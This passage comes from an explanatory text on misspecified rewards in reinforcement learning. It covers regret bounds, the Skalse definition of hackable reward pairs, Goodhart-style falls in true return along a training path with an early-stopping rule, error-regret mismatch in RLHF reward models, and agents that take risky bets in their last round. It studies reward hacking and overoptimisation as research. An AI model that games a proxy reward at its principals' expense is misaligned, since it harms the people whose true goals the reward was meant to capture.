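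*Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* (2021) uses a more realistic stock, whose growth slows as it approaches the environment's capacity, and divides it into discrete levels to form an MDP. The study also varies how accurately the harvester perceives those levels, which matters because an agent can hardly preserve a useful stock if it can't tell when the stock is low. Most of the inaccurate representations lowered reward, although a few of intermediate complexity raised it by about 1 per cent.

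An agent's reason to preserve something can also disappear near the end of its task. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) models an agent whose activity ends when it exhausts a budget, which in one example is a user's satisfaction with an AI system's answers. The value of a policy is the immediate reward, with losses cut off once the budget is gone, plus the future reward if the budget survives. If the agent has a budget of 1 and an even chance of winning or losing 3, it can lose only 1 and someone else bears the rest, so a fair bet gives the agent an expected gain of 1. When many rounds remain, the prospect of losing them makes the agent cautious, but in the last round it has no future reward to protect.

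### Damage that nobody can undo

The footpaths in the original example can recover. If the owner notices the neglect after seven years and switches the agent to full upkeep, the stock climbs from 1.05 back towards 5. She loses 4 in total for each year of neglect, counting the years of recovery, so she loses 28 overall. Averaged over an unlimited future, this loss is zero per year.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a general result of this kind for *communicating* MDPs, in which the agent can reach every state from every other. The result assumes perfect corrigibility, which here means that people can replace the agent's policy with the right one after some number of steps. In a communicating MDP, the best long-run average reward is the same from every state, so no policy the agent followed before the correction can lower it. The thesis proves this only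 for γ = 1 and conjectures something similar for γ close to 1.

The criterion is very lenient because no finite loss changes a long-run average. A loss of 28,000 counts the same as a loss of 28. The assumption of perfect corrigibility also rules out cases where the owner notices too late or can't get the agent to change course.

Suppose now that the paths become permanently impassable if their stock ever falls below 1. After seven years of neglect, the owner can still restore them at a total cost of 28. After eight years, the stock is 0.84 and upkeep no longer works. From then on, the best she can do is cut firewood, worth 1 a year, instead of enjoying the paths, worth 5, so she loses about 4 every year. Correcting the objective no longer helps, because she cannot reach the corner of the polytope that she wants. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) responds to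 this risk with agents that preserve their ability to pursue other objectives, on the grounds that this often preserves their ability to pursue the correct one, even when nobody knows what it is.

The owner would have little warning of the eighth year, because the stock falls by only 0.21, less than in any earlier year, and the agent delivers the same amount of firewood as always.

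## Regret: measuring and bounding the loss

Regret measures how far the true return of the agent's policy falls short of the best achievable true return. This definition doesn't specify where the agent starts, how long it runs or how large a loss must be to matter, and different choices can make the same behaviour look harmless or disastrous.

### Four versions of regret

*Regret from a state* s is V*(s) − V^π(s), where V^π(s) is the true return of policy π when the agent starts in s, and V*(s) is the highest true return achievable from there. At the village well with the stronger pump and γ = 0.9, the agent that counts only water has a regret of 23 from a full well and 19 from a low one. Regret from the low well is smaller because it leaves out the loss from the well already being low. Once the woodcutting agent has permanently ruined the footpaths, its regret from then on is zero, because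 no policy can do better than cutting wood. An owner who wants to count the damage has to measure regret from the agent's initial state.

*Total regret* over T steps is usually defined for learning agents, as in *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020):

total regret = T·g* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

Here g* is the highest achievable long-run average reward and r_t is the reward at step t. Gentle pumping earns the villagers a true reward of 11 a day. Constant hard pumping earns 15 on the first day and 8 on every later day, so its total regret after T days is 3T − 7. This regret is negative for the first two days, when hard pumping seems to beat the optimum. It reaches 2,993 after 1,000 days, though that total alone doesn't show when the losses occurred.

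*Average regret* is the total regret divided by T. For the well it is 3 − 7/T, which approaches 3 a day as T grows. Dividing by T makes horizons of different lengths comparable, but over a long horizon it hides temporary losses, such as those from the seven years of neglected footpaths.

*Scaled regret* divides regret by the gap between the best and worst policies. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses this version because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies unscaled regret by ten without changing anyone's preferences. The worst policy at the well alternates hard pumping and rest, for a true return of 78.9, so the agent's scaled regret is 23/31.1, or 74 per cent. If the pump also had a setting that contaminated the well, with a return of −1,000, the same behaviour would have a scaled regret of 2 per cent, although the villagers would be no better off.

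### Large regret without harm

A principal can have large regret and still be better off than before. Suppose the villagers used to alternate hard pumping and rest. The agent raises their true return from 78.9 to 87, a gain of about 8, but its regret is 23. Neth makes the same distinction for end states, between actual and ideal proxy loss.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy that is correlated with the true reward under a reference policy, and getting a lower true return than that policy did. The pumping agent would not be reward hacking by this definition if the reference policy were alternation, but its true return falls short of gentle pumping's by the full 23. The villagers can use the comparison with past practice to decide whether to switch the agent off, and regret to see how much they could gain from a better objective.

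### Why a wrong objective keeps costing

The pumping agent's total regret grows in proportion to time because nothing it learns reduces the regret it adds at each step. More data about the water only confirms that hard pumping yields more. A wrong objective doesn't always cause linear growth, since it may still select a policy with the best long-run average, as it did with the original pump. But if the policy falls short of that average, the shortfall recurs for as long as the agent runs.

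A learner that observes the true reward can do better, even if it starts without knowing the rewards or the transition probabilities. The UCRL2 algorithm acts on the most favourable model consistent with its data. According to *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024), its total regret is at most of order DS√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and D is the *diameter*, the expected number of steps needed to travel between the two states furthest apart. Dividing by T gives a bound on average regret that shrinks like 1/√T.

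*Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives the constants. With probability above 1 − δ, average regret is at most

34·D·S·√(A·log(T/δ)/T)

For a problem the size of the well (D = 1, S = 2, A = 2), with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, this bound is still above 1 after 100,000 steps, so it guarantees nothing. It is 0.39 after a million steps and 0.045 after a hundred million. At one step a day, a million steps would take about 2,700 years. Average regret is guaranteed to vanish eventually, which it isn't when the objective is wrong, but this may take far too long for the villagers.

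In the worst case, every algorithm's regret grows at least on the order of √T. *Tightening Exploration* cites a lower bound of order √(DSAT), and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives one of order √(H²SAT) for tasks that restart every H steps.

*On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a regret bound that combines sublinear and linear growth. Over K episodes, regret is at most of order √K + Kζ, multiplied by factors for the size of the problem, where ζ measures how far the learner's models are from the truth. The fault is in the models rather than the objective, but it leaves a similar linear term. If ζ is 0.01, the two terms are equal after 10,000 episodes, and after a million the linear term is ten times as large.

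### A bound from the largest error

If the proxy reward differs from the true reward by at most a small amount e in every state, regret can't be very large.

1. For any policy, the proxy return and the true return differ by at most e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ).
2. The best policy's proxy return is therefore at most e/(1 − γ) below its true return.
3. The agent's chosen policy has at least as high a proxy return as the best policy.
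4. The chosen policy's true return is at most e/(1 − γ) below its proxy return.

Adding the two possible losses gives

regret ≤ 2e/(1 − γ)

An invented example comes close to this limit. An agent chooses between two absorbing options, which it can never leave once chosen. Option A is worth 0.60 a step and option B is worth 0.41. The proxy scores them 0.50 and 0.51, so e is 0.10 and the agent picks B. At γ = 0.99 it loses 0.19 × 100 = 19, and the bound is 20. At γ = 0.9 it loses 1.9, and the bound is 2. The bound contains 2e rather than e because the proxy can score the better option too low and the worse one too high, each by as much as e.

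The bound can also be much too high. At the well, leaving out the stream makes the proxy wrong by 5 on days when the stream runs and by 0 on other days. Adding 2.5 to every proxy reward wouldn't change the agent's behaviour but would reduce the largest error to 2.5. The bound would then be 50, more than twice the regret of 23. The bound depends only on the largest error, not on which policies the errors favour.

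### Overrated options

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a tighter bound for choosing from any set of options. Let f(x) be the true value of option x and f̂(x) its proxy value. If x* is the truly best option and x̂ is the one with the highest proxy value, then

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ min over x of {[f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)]} + max over x of [f̂(x) − f(x)]

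(For infinite sets, the theorem uses the infimum and supremum instead of the minimum and maximum.) The first part is small if at least one good option isn't badly underrated, but the second is small only if no option is badly overrated. Regret can therefore stay low even if the designer underrates most of the good options, whereas overrating a single bad one may be enough to make it high.

The f(x) terms in the first part cancel, leaving f(x*) − f̂(x̂). Regret is this amount plus the overestimate of the chosen option, and the theorem replaces that overestimate with the largest overestimate of any option. The bound is exact when the agent chooses the most overestimated option. In the two-option example, the true values are 60 and 41 and the proxy values are 50 and 51, so the agent chooses the second option, which is overestimated by 10. The bound is (60 − 51) + 10 = 19, which equals the actual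 regret.

The bound is also exact in the well example. Counting only water underrates gentle pumping by 50, alternation by 26.3 and constant hard pumping by 5. The largest overestimate is therefore −5, and the bound is (110 − 82) − 5 = 23. Leaving a benefit out of the reward never overrates a policy in absolute terms, but it favours the policies that provide the least of that benefit.

Buckman and colleagues also use a small example to show that their bound is tight. Two options have true values of 0 and 1, and the proxy gives both a value of 1. Their proof breaks the tie in favour of the better option, which would make regret 0 against a bound of 1. The example works if the agent picks the worse option, because regret is then 1 and equals the bound.

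Buckman and colleagues mainly study an agent that has to choose a policy using a fixed set of recorded data. If the agent doesn't allow for uncertainty in its estimates, it needs good data on every policy, because any policy with little data may look better than it is. They argue that high regret is likely in practice, since most policies are bad and no realistic dataset covers them all.

The paper shows that subtracting a penalty for uncertainty removes the second part of the bound. Suppose the estimate for the best policy may be wrong by 2 and the estimate for some untried policy by 30. The bound is 2 + 30 = 32 without a penalty and 2 × 2 = 4 with a full one. This works only if the stated uncertainty is at least as large as the actual error, and the paper identifies no principled way to ensure that for neural networks. Data that omit the stream would also give no sign that the agent should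 be uncertain about it.

### Low error on the data, high regret in use

Designers who learn a reward function from data usually know its average error on test examples but not its maximum error. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret. It also proves that for any fixed expected test error, some realistic data distributions allow a reward function with that error to produce a policy with high regret. The paper calls this an *error-regret mismatch*.

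These results are compatible because the guarantee starts with a fixed data distribution, and how small the error must be depends on that distribution. The negative result instead fixes the error first and then chooses a distribution for which that error is too large.

For the guarantee, suppose the rarest combination of state and action makes up a share d of the data. An average error of ε then allows an error of at most ε/d in any one combination, since a larger one would raise the average above ε by itself. Putting this into the basic bound gives

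regret ≤ 2ε/(d(1 − γ))

Guaranteeing regret below L therefore requires an average error below L·d·(1 − γ)/2. In a problem with a million combinations, d is at most one in a million, so at γ = 0.99, guaranteeing regret below 1 requires an average error below 0.000000005.

For the negative result, suppose a policy has high regret and the state-action combinations it uses make up only a share p of the data. Suppose also that the proxy reward is too high by Δ in those combinations and exact everywhere else, with Δ large enough to make this policy the best under the proxy. The average error is then pΔ. For any fixed ε, a small enough p brings this error below ε, and the agent still chooses the bad policy.

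In the two-option example, suppose the proxy now scores option A correctly at 0.60 but scores B at 0.61 instead of 0.41. The agent picks B and loses 19. If B makes up 1 per cent of the test set, the average error is 0.002, and if it makes up 0.1 per cent, the average error is 0.0002. The loss is 19 in both cases because the agent always picks B, however rarely B appears in the test set.

Fluri and colleagues identify this *distributional shift* as the main source of the mismatch. Training moves the agent away from the behaviour that produced the data and towards whatever the reward function scores highly. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the resulting error using the reward model's error on its training data and a coefficient for how far the policy has moved from that data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning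 from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the process in language models, where a reward model is trained on the original model's answers and then scores new answers that become steadily less like them.

### What regularisation changes

Regularisation limits the shift by penalising the agent for departing from a reference policy, but Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist with the techniques developers commonly use when training from human feedback.

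*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. In its example, a language model has a small probability of producing a bad output. The true reward is 0 for a good output and −1 for a bad one, but an automated judge gives good outputs 0 and bad ones a positive score. Training with a Kullback–Leibler penalty multiplies each output's probability by e^(β × score) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A higher β means a weaker penalty.

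The table applies this formula with a bad-output probability of 0.001, assuming the judge gives bad outputs a score of 1. The judge's mean squared error on the original model's outputs is 0.004 throughout.

| β | Share of bad outputs after training |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 96% |

A strong enough penalty prevents the harm, but the strength needed depends on how rare the bad outputs are and how much the judge overrates them, neither of which can be determined from the average error alone.

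Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that regret in this setting is at most β/2 times the variance of the reward error on the labelled data, times a *coverage factor*. This factor is the largest ratio of an output's probability under the trained models relevant to the bound to its probability in the labelled data. With β = 10 and labels drawn from the original model, the variance is 0.004 but the coverage factor is 957, so the bound is about 19, while the actual regret is 1.6. Their regret counts the penalty as part of the objective, so zero regret means only that the model is the best available under that penalty.

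*Correlated Proxies* proves a more favourable result for a different penalty, on the chi-squared divergence between the states and actions that the agent and the reference policy visit. With this penalty, optimising the proxy improves the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the required strength as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and r is its correlation with the true reward, both under the reference policy. The strength is 0.44σ when r is 0.9 and 0.14σ when r is 0.99.

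This does not contradict Fluri and colleagues, because they measure regret against the optimum, while *Correlated Proxies* measures improvement over the reference policy. An agent under an extremely strong penalty copies the reference policy, so it does no new harm but has all of that policy's regret.

### Large errors that do no harm

Errors in a reward matter only if they change what the agent does. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) studies learners that find the best action even though their reward models can't represent the true rewards.

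In their simplest example, a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions with true rewards of 20 and 18. Its model assumes that the first reward is three times the second, so it can only represent pairs of the form (3θ, θ). The closest such pair is (28.5, 9.5), which is wrong by 8.5 on both actions, although the true rewards differ by only 2. Whatever mixture of observations the learner collects, its least-squares estimate of θ lies between 20/3 and 18. Because this estimate is always positive, the learner correctly ranks the first action higher and has no regret if it follows its estimates. The bound from the largest error would allow a loss of 17 per step.

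Now suppose the true rewards are 2 and 3. The model's smallest possible error is only 1.75, but it still ranks the first action higher, so the learner loses 1 at every step.

Banerjee and Gopalan call a set of true rewards *robust* if the fitted model picks the best action no matter how often the learner has sampled each action. In the example, the rewards are robust if the first exceeds the second and both are positive. They prove that two standard algorithms have total regret of order √T when the rewards are robust and observations are noisy, though the result for one algorithm requires a slightly stronger condition. In the worst case over all rewards at a given distance from the model, regret grows linearly for any algorithm.

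They extend the idea to MDPs with a fixed number of steps H, using an algorithm that fits the long-run value of each action backwards from the final step. At each step, the fitted values have to pick the best action in every state, given any next-step values that also do so. This must remain true if the observed frequencies of transitions differ from their expected values by up to δ. The algorithm then finds an optimal policy with probability above 1 − ε after

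ln(S²AH/ε)/(2δ²)

episodes. With ten states, five actions, ten steps, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 57,600 episodes. The size of the error in the fitted values doesn't appear in the formula.

These learners observe the true reward, unlike an agent with a fixed proxy, but the same reasoning explains why the farmer in the earlier example lost nothing even though the crop weights were badly wrong. This reasoning is less useful in advance, because checking the condition requires knowing which actions are truly best. Fluri and colleagues show that harmful reward functions exist at every level of test error, but they don't show how often training produces one.

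### A distance that tracks regret

Skalse and colleagues look for a measure of distance between reward functions that predicts regret. The size of the difference between two functions doesn't work, because multiplying a reward by a thousand takes it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A very small reward is also close to its negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

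Their STARC metrics first remove differences that can't affect the ranking of policies. These include any bonus for entering a state that the agent pays back on leaving it, and differences that average out over the possible next states. The metrics then rescale both functions to a standard size and measure the distance d between them. Suppose the proxy ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. The true return lost by moving from π₁ to π₂ is then at most

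U × (best true return − worst true return) × d

where U is a constant for the environment. A matching lower bound, with a smaller constant, holds for at least one such pair of policies. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case scaled regret, and any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random MDPs with 32 states. A standard STARC metric correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 and 0.782 for two earlier measures. The correlation is imperfect partly because the theorem covers moves between any two policies, while the experiment compared only optimal ones. Two reward functions may rank many mediocre policies differently and still have the same best policy. Computing the distance also requires the true reward, so the metrics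 are more useful for testing reward-learning methods than for checking a proxy when nobody can specify the true reward.

### When the reward is partly known

A principal who can't state her true reward may still be able to give a range that contains it. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, choose the policy with the smallest possible regret in the worst case. The calculation has three steps:

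- the regret of policy π under reward r is the best return under r minus the return of π under r;
- the maximum regret of π is its highest regret under any feasible r;
- the *minimax regret* is the lowest maximum regret that any policy achieves.

If the minimax regret is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ, whichever feasible reward is the true one.

Suppose the villagers know only that each day the stream runs is worth between 0 and 5 units of water. For any policy, regret is highest at one end of this range.

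| Policy with the stronger pump | Regret if the stream is worth 0 | Regret if it is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pump gently | 22 | 0 |
| Always pump hard | 0 | 23 |
| Choose gentle pumping with probability 0.51, otherwise hard | 11.2 | 11.2 |

Randomising halves the maximum regret. The more common *maximin* rule, which maximises the worst-case return, would choose constant hard pumping. Every policy's return is lowest when the stream is worth nothing, so maximin gives the stream no weight, as the faulty proxy did.

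Regan and Boutilier also use minimax regret to decide what to ask the principal. They ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether a day of running stream is worth at least 2.5 units of water. If the villagers say yes, gentle pumping is best throughout the remaining range and the minimax regret falls to zero, even though the exact value is still unknown. If they say no, the minimax regret falls to about 0.5.

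In random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards, the method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It left 68 per cent of the original uncertainty about the rewards unresolved, because most of that uncertainty did not affect the choice of policy. In a problem of allocating computing resources between two servers, it needed questions about only 12 per cent of the 900 combinations of state and action. Exact calculation was feasible only for small MDPs, but an approximation was much faster and had an average error well under 10 per cent.

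The guarantee also depends on the feasible set containing the true reward. If nobody has thought of the stream, the set contains only the reward for water. The method then recommends constant hard pumping and calculates a maximum regret of zero, while the villagers' actual regret is 23.

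## When a higher proxy score means a lower true return

Regret compares an agent's final policy to the best one available. It doesn't cover the earlier policies the agent passes through during training, although most training methods improve a policy in steps and a developer can stop after any of them. True return may rise for a while and then fall as the proxy return keeps rising. This can happen only if the two rewards rank some policies in opposite order, and even then it depends on which policies the agent passes through.

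### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If J₁ is the proxy return and J₂ the true return, this means that there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

An agent may be able to switch from a policy π to another policy π′ that has a higher proxy return but a lower true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and no increase in the proxy return can lower the true return, whatever policies the agent tries in between. A switch may still raise one return and leave the other unchanged.

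In one example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and it can clean more than one. The owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be hackable or unhackable, depending on how large they are. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen.

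The proxy that omits the kitchen is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. A policy of cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. A policy of cleaning only the attic, and doing so with probability 0.5, has an expected return of 0.5 under both rewards. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

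### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies in a finite MDP, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two are *equivalent* (they rank all policies in the same order) or at least one is *trivial* (it gives every policy the same return). So if neither is trivial, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

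The proof relies on returns being linear in the occupancy measure.

1. Take a policy whose occupancy measure is inside the polytope, so that a small move in any direction leads to another policy.
2. All points with the same proxy return as this policy lie on a flat surface through it, and so do all points with the same true return. If the two surfaces cross, there is a wedge between them where the proxy return is higher and the true return is lower.
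3. An unhackable, non-trivial pair must therefore have the same surface. If the two returns rise on opposite sides of it, the pair is hackable. If they rise on the same side, the rankings agree everywhere, because the surfaces through all other points are parallel.

The theorem holds for any set of policies that contains a small region of this kind. One such set is all policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best, so ruling out bad policies doesn't make a proxy unhackable.

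The village well with the original pump is hackable, even though an agent that maximises water there chooses the villagers' best policy. Suppose the agent makes one random choice at the start, to pump gently for ever with probability 0.65 or hard for ever with probability 0.35. Its water total is 52.0 and its true return is 86.2. Switching to a policy that alternates between hard pumping and rest raises the water total to 52.6 but lowers the true return to 78.9. An agent that kept looking for more water would eventually reach constant gentle pumping, which has a true return of 110.

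### Finite sets of policies

For a finite set of policies, however, such as all deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some other reward function that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the original function into its opposite, avoiding trivial reward functions along the way. At some point, two policies that the original function ranked differently become tied. The reward function at the first such point completes the pair.

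*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem. The original requires only that two policies have different occupancy measures, but the theorem also needs a set of policies whose occupancy measures don't all lie on one line. With just two policies, for example, a non-trivial reward must rank one above the other, so two such rewards either give the same ranking or are hackable.

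A true reward function may have few suitable proxies. Skalse and colleagues examined a problem with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Reward functions could produce 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of these policies. For each of those 12 rankings, only two of the six pairs of policies could have equal returns without making all four equal.

An unhackable proxy can still have high regret. With the stronger pump, a proxy that values a day of running stream at 22/9 units of water gives the same return to gentle pumping and constant hard pumping, and a lower return to alternation. The proxy is unhackable among these deterministic policies because it never reverses the villagers' ranking of them. But the agent might break the tie by choosing constant hard pumping, which has a regret of 23.

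### How likely and how large

The theorem proves that a harmful switch exists but doesn't show how likely an agent is to make it or how much true return it would lose. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They note that some disagreements hardly matter. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, even if its proxy would score that policy badly. They still suggest that a reward for a narrow task can't be safe to optimise unless it encodes broad human values. That suggestion goes further than the theorem, and they caution against drawing strong conclusions from the theorem.

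The definition remains in use, sometimes in modified form. Skalse's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a section on unhackable rewards. Wang, Tian and colleagues, in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describe the definition as covering cases where optimising a proxy strictly lowers true performance, but the definition requires only that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability doesn't determine whether the policy an agent learns is beneficial or harmful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition "particularly strict" and applies it only to the policy that maximises the proxy and a reference policy, which tests a change of policy that the agent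 might actually make.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem to agents that have the correct reward but plan with the wrong transition probabilities. Returns are not linear in those probabilities, so the paper replaces the argument from flat surfaces with one about small changes to a policy. If some change raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, the models rank two policies in opposite orders. If no such change exists at any policy, and neither model is trivial, they rank all policies the same way. This argument also covers rewards, so the original theorem follows as a special case. The result for finite sets does not hold for transition models.

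The paper also introduces a tolerance ε, which ignores a disagreement unless both returns differ by more than ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the two models assign probabilities that differ by at most δ in total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of next states. No disagreement above the tolerance is possible if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

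½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this safe horizon is 11 steps. It is longer for a reward error of the same size. By the same reasoning as the earlier bound on regret, a proxy reward that is wrong by at most e at each step allows no disagreement above ε when the horizon is at most ε/e, which is 100 steps for e = 0.01 and ε = 1. Making both errors a hundred times smaller extends the safe horizon to 101 steps for the transition model and 10,000 for the reward.

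### How an agent climbs the polytope

Training visits only some of the policies that the theorem covers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) proposes a practical sign of overoptimisation, in which the proxy return rises between two training steps while an independent measure of task performance falls. It also distinguishes three quantities: the largest gap between proxy and true return over all policies, the gap that the agent reaches, and the largest fall in true return during training.

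In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues explain such falls geometrically. They assume that training roughly follows *steepest ascent*, moving the occupancy measure in whatever direction raises the proxy return fastest. Inside the polytope, this is the direction of the proxy reward, so true return also rises if the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90 degrees. At a face of the polytope, the occupancy measure has to turn and follow the face in the direction that still raises the proxy return. True return may then keep rising or start to fall. Each new face forces another turn, after which true return may also fall.

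Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle between the proxy and true rewards with a STARC metric, which ignores any part of the rewards that can't affect the ranking of policies. On a face, true return can fall only if this angle is larger than the angle between the proxy and the face's perpendicular, so a small angle between the rewards makes a fall less likely. The proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, so later faces lie closer to a right angle with the proxy direction, and true return is more likely to fall on them.

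In the invented example of the well with the stronger pump, the polytope is two-dimensional, with the water total as the first coordinate and the stream total as the second. It is a triangle with corners at (60, 10) for gentle pumping, (52.6, 5.3) for alternation and (82, 1) for constant hard pumping. An agent that picks its actions at random starts inside the triangle, at (62, 5.5), with a true return of 89.5.

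If the proxy counts only water, the agent first moves straight to (71, 5.5), on the edge between gentle and hard pumping, and true return rises to 98.5. From there it can get more water only by following the edge to (82, 1). Along the way, it loses 9 units of stream for every 22 units of water it gains. Those 9 units are worth 45 to the villagers, so true return falls to 87. The table compares this proxy with two that give the stream some weight.

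| Proxy value of a day of running stream (true value 5) | Angle to true reward | True return on reaching the edge | True return at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.7° | 98.5 | 87 |
| 2 | 15.3° | 106.3 | 87 |
| 3 | 7.1° | 106.8 | 110 |

The proxy with a value of 2 is much closer to the true reward than the proxy that ignores the stream, but it produces a larger fall in true return because the agent gains more before it turns. With a value of 3, the agent turns the other way along the edge and reaches the best policy. Karwowski and colleagues found a similar jump between corners in a problem with two states and two actions.

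They measure distances and angles between occupancy measures rather than attribute totals. In their coordinates, the path for the water-only proxy peaks at 92.1 instead of 98.5, but each of the three paths still ends at the same corner.

### How often true return fell

Karwowski and colleagues tested four families of small MDPs:

- grids from 2 × 2 to 14 × 14 cells, with two kinds of reward;
- grids with a cliff that the agent might slip over;
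- MDPs with random transitions and between 2 and 512 states;
- tree-shaped MDPs with depths from 2 to 9.

For each problem, the researchers drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward and blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies. They used discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99 and trained policies at increasing optimisation pressure, with two methods that gradually make the agent's choices less random. True return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 results, which count each proxy under both methods.

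This percentage depends on the method used to generate the rewards. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* called drawing rewards uniformly at random "an extremely dubious assumption", since two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost at right angles. Blending the true reward with a random one partly answers this objection, because it produces proxies at many distances from the true reward. But designers don't choose proxies this way, so the percentage is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

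In further tests on random MDPs, larger angles between the proxy and the true reward were associated with larger falls in true return (correlation 0.29). True return also tended to peak later when the proxy was closer to the true reward. It fell slightly less for short-sighted agents (correlation with the discount factor 0.07). The number of states had no detectable effect, so these tests give no reason to expect the problem to disappear in larger environments.

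### When to stop

The geometry also gives a rule for stopping before true return falls. Suppose a designer doesn't know the true reward but knows that its angle to the proxy is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a move from one policy to another could lower the true return if and only if

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy reward

The distance is between the two occupancy measures, and the length is that of the proxy reward after removing the parts that can't affect the ranking. The agent should stop before the first move that satisfies this inequality. True return then never falls along the path, for any true reward within the angle θ. One more move would lower it for at least one such reward. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round, but its corollary states the rule correctly.)

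The rule, applied to the well's attribute totals with θ set to the actual angle, stops the water-only agent at (71, 5.5) because moving along the edge would gain only 0.93 of water per unit of distance, below the threshold of 0.98. The villagers keep a true return of 98.5 instead of 87. But the rule also stops the agent whose proxy values the stream at 3. That agent's true return is 106.8 when it stops, and continuing would have raised it to 110. The rule stops it anyway because some other reward within the same angle would fall.

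In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but the average loss of true return ranged from about 10 per cent in random MDPs to 44 per cent in the cliff grids. The median loss in random MDPs was only about 0.1 per cent, so a minority of runs with large losses accounts for most of the average in that environment. In some runs, stopping early raised true return, by as much as 62 per cent. Among runs where true return would otherwise have fallen, the break-even point on the fitted line is a fall of about 21 per cent of the range between the worst and best policies. For smaller falls, stopping early lost more true return on average than it preserved. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

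They also derive a method that searches all policies, rather than one training path, for the policy with the highest worst-case true return when the true reward lies within the angle θ of the proxy. The method penalises movement at right angles to the proxy reward. They tested only the stopping rule, and they had to approximate steepest ascent because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

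Both methods need a reliable value for θ. A designer might estimate it from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of some policies. If the estimate is too high, the agent stops earlier than necessary. If it is too low, true return can fall as far as it would without the rule.

The rule can also show when to ask for more information. Karwowski and colleagues propose, but do not test, a variant in which the agent pauses at the stopping point, obtains a better estimate of the true reward and continues. They prove that this variant reaches the best policy if the estimates eventually become exact. The villagers would need to supply much less than an exact estimate. When the water-only agent pauses at (71, 5.5), they only have to say whether 9 days of running stream are worth more to them than 22 units of water.

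## Rewarding means as if they were ends

A designer may reward a state because good outcomes usually follow it, and the agent may then collect that reward repeatedly without ever reaching those outcomes. This error arises only when decisions are made in sequence, whereas an objective that omits an attribute or gives it the wrong weight can harm a single decision as easily as a long series.

A *terminal goal* is something the principal wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something she wants because it leads to a terminal one. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She could make this same choice because she likes the taste of vegetables or because she dislikes it but eats them for her health. In the first case, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. In the second, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

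### Reward and value

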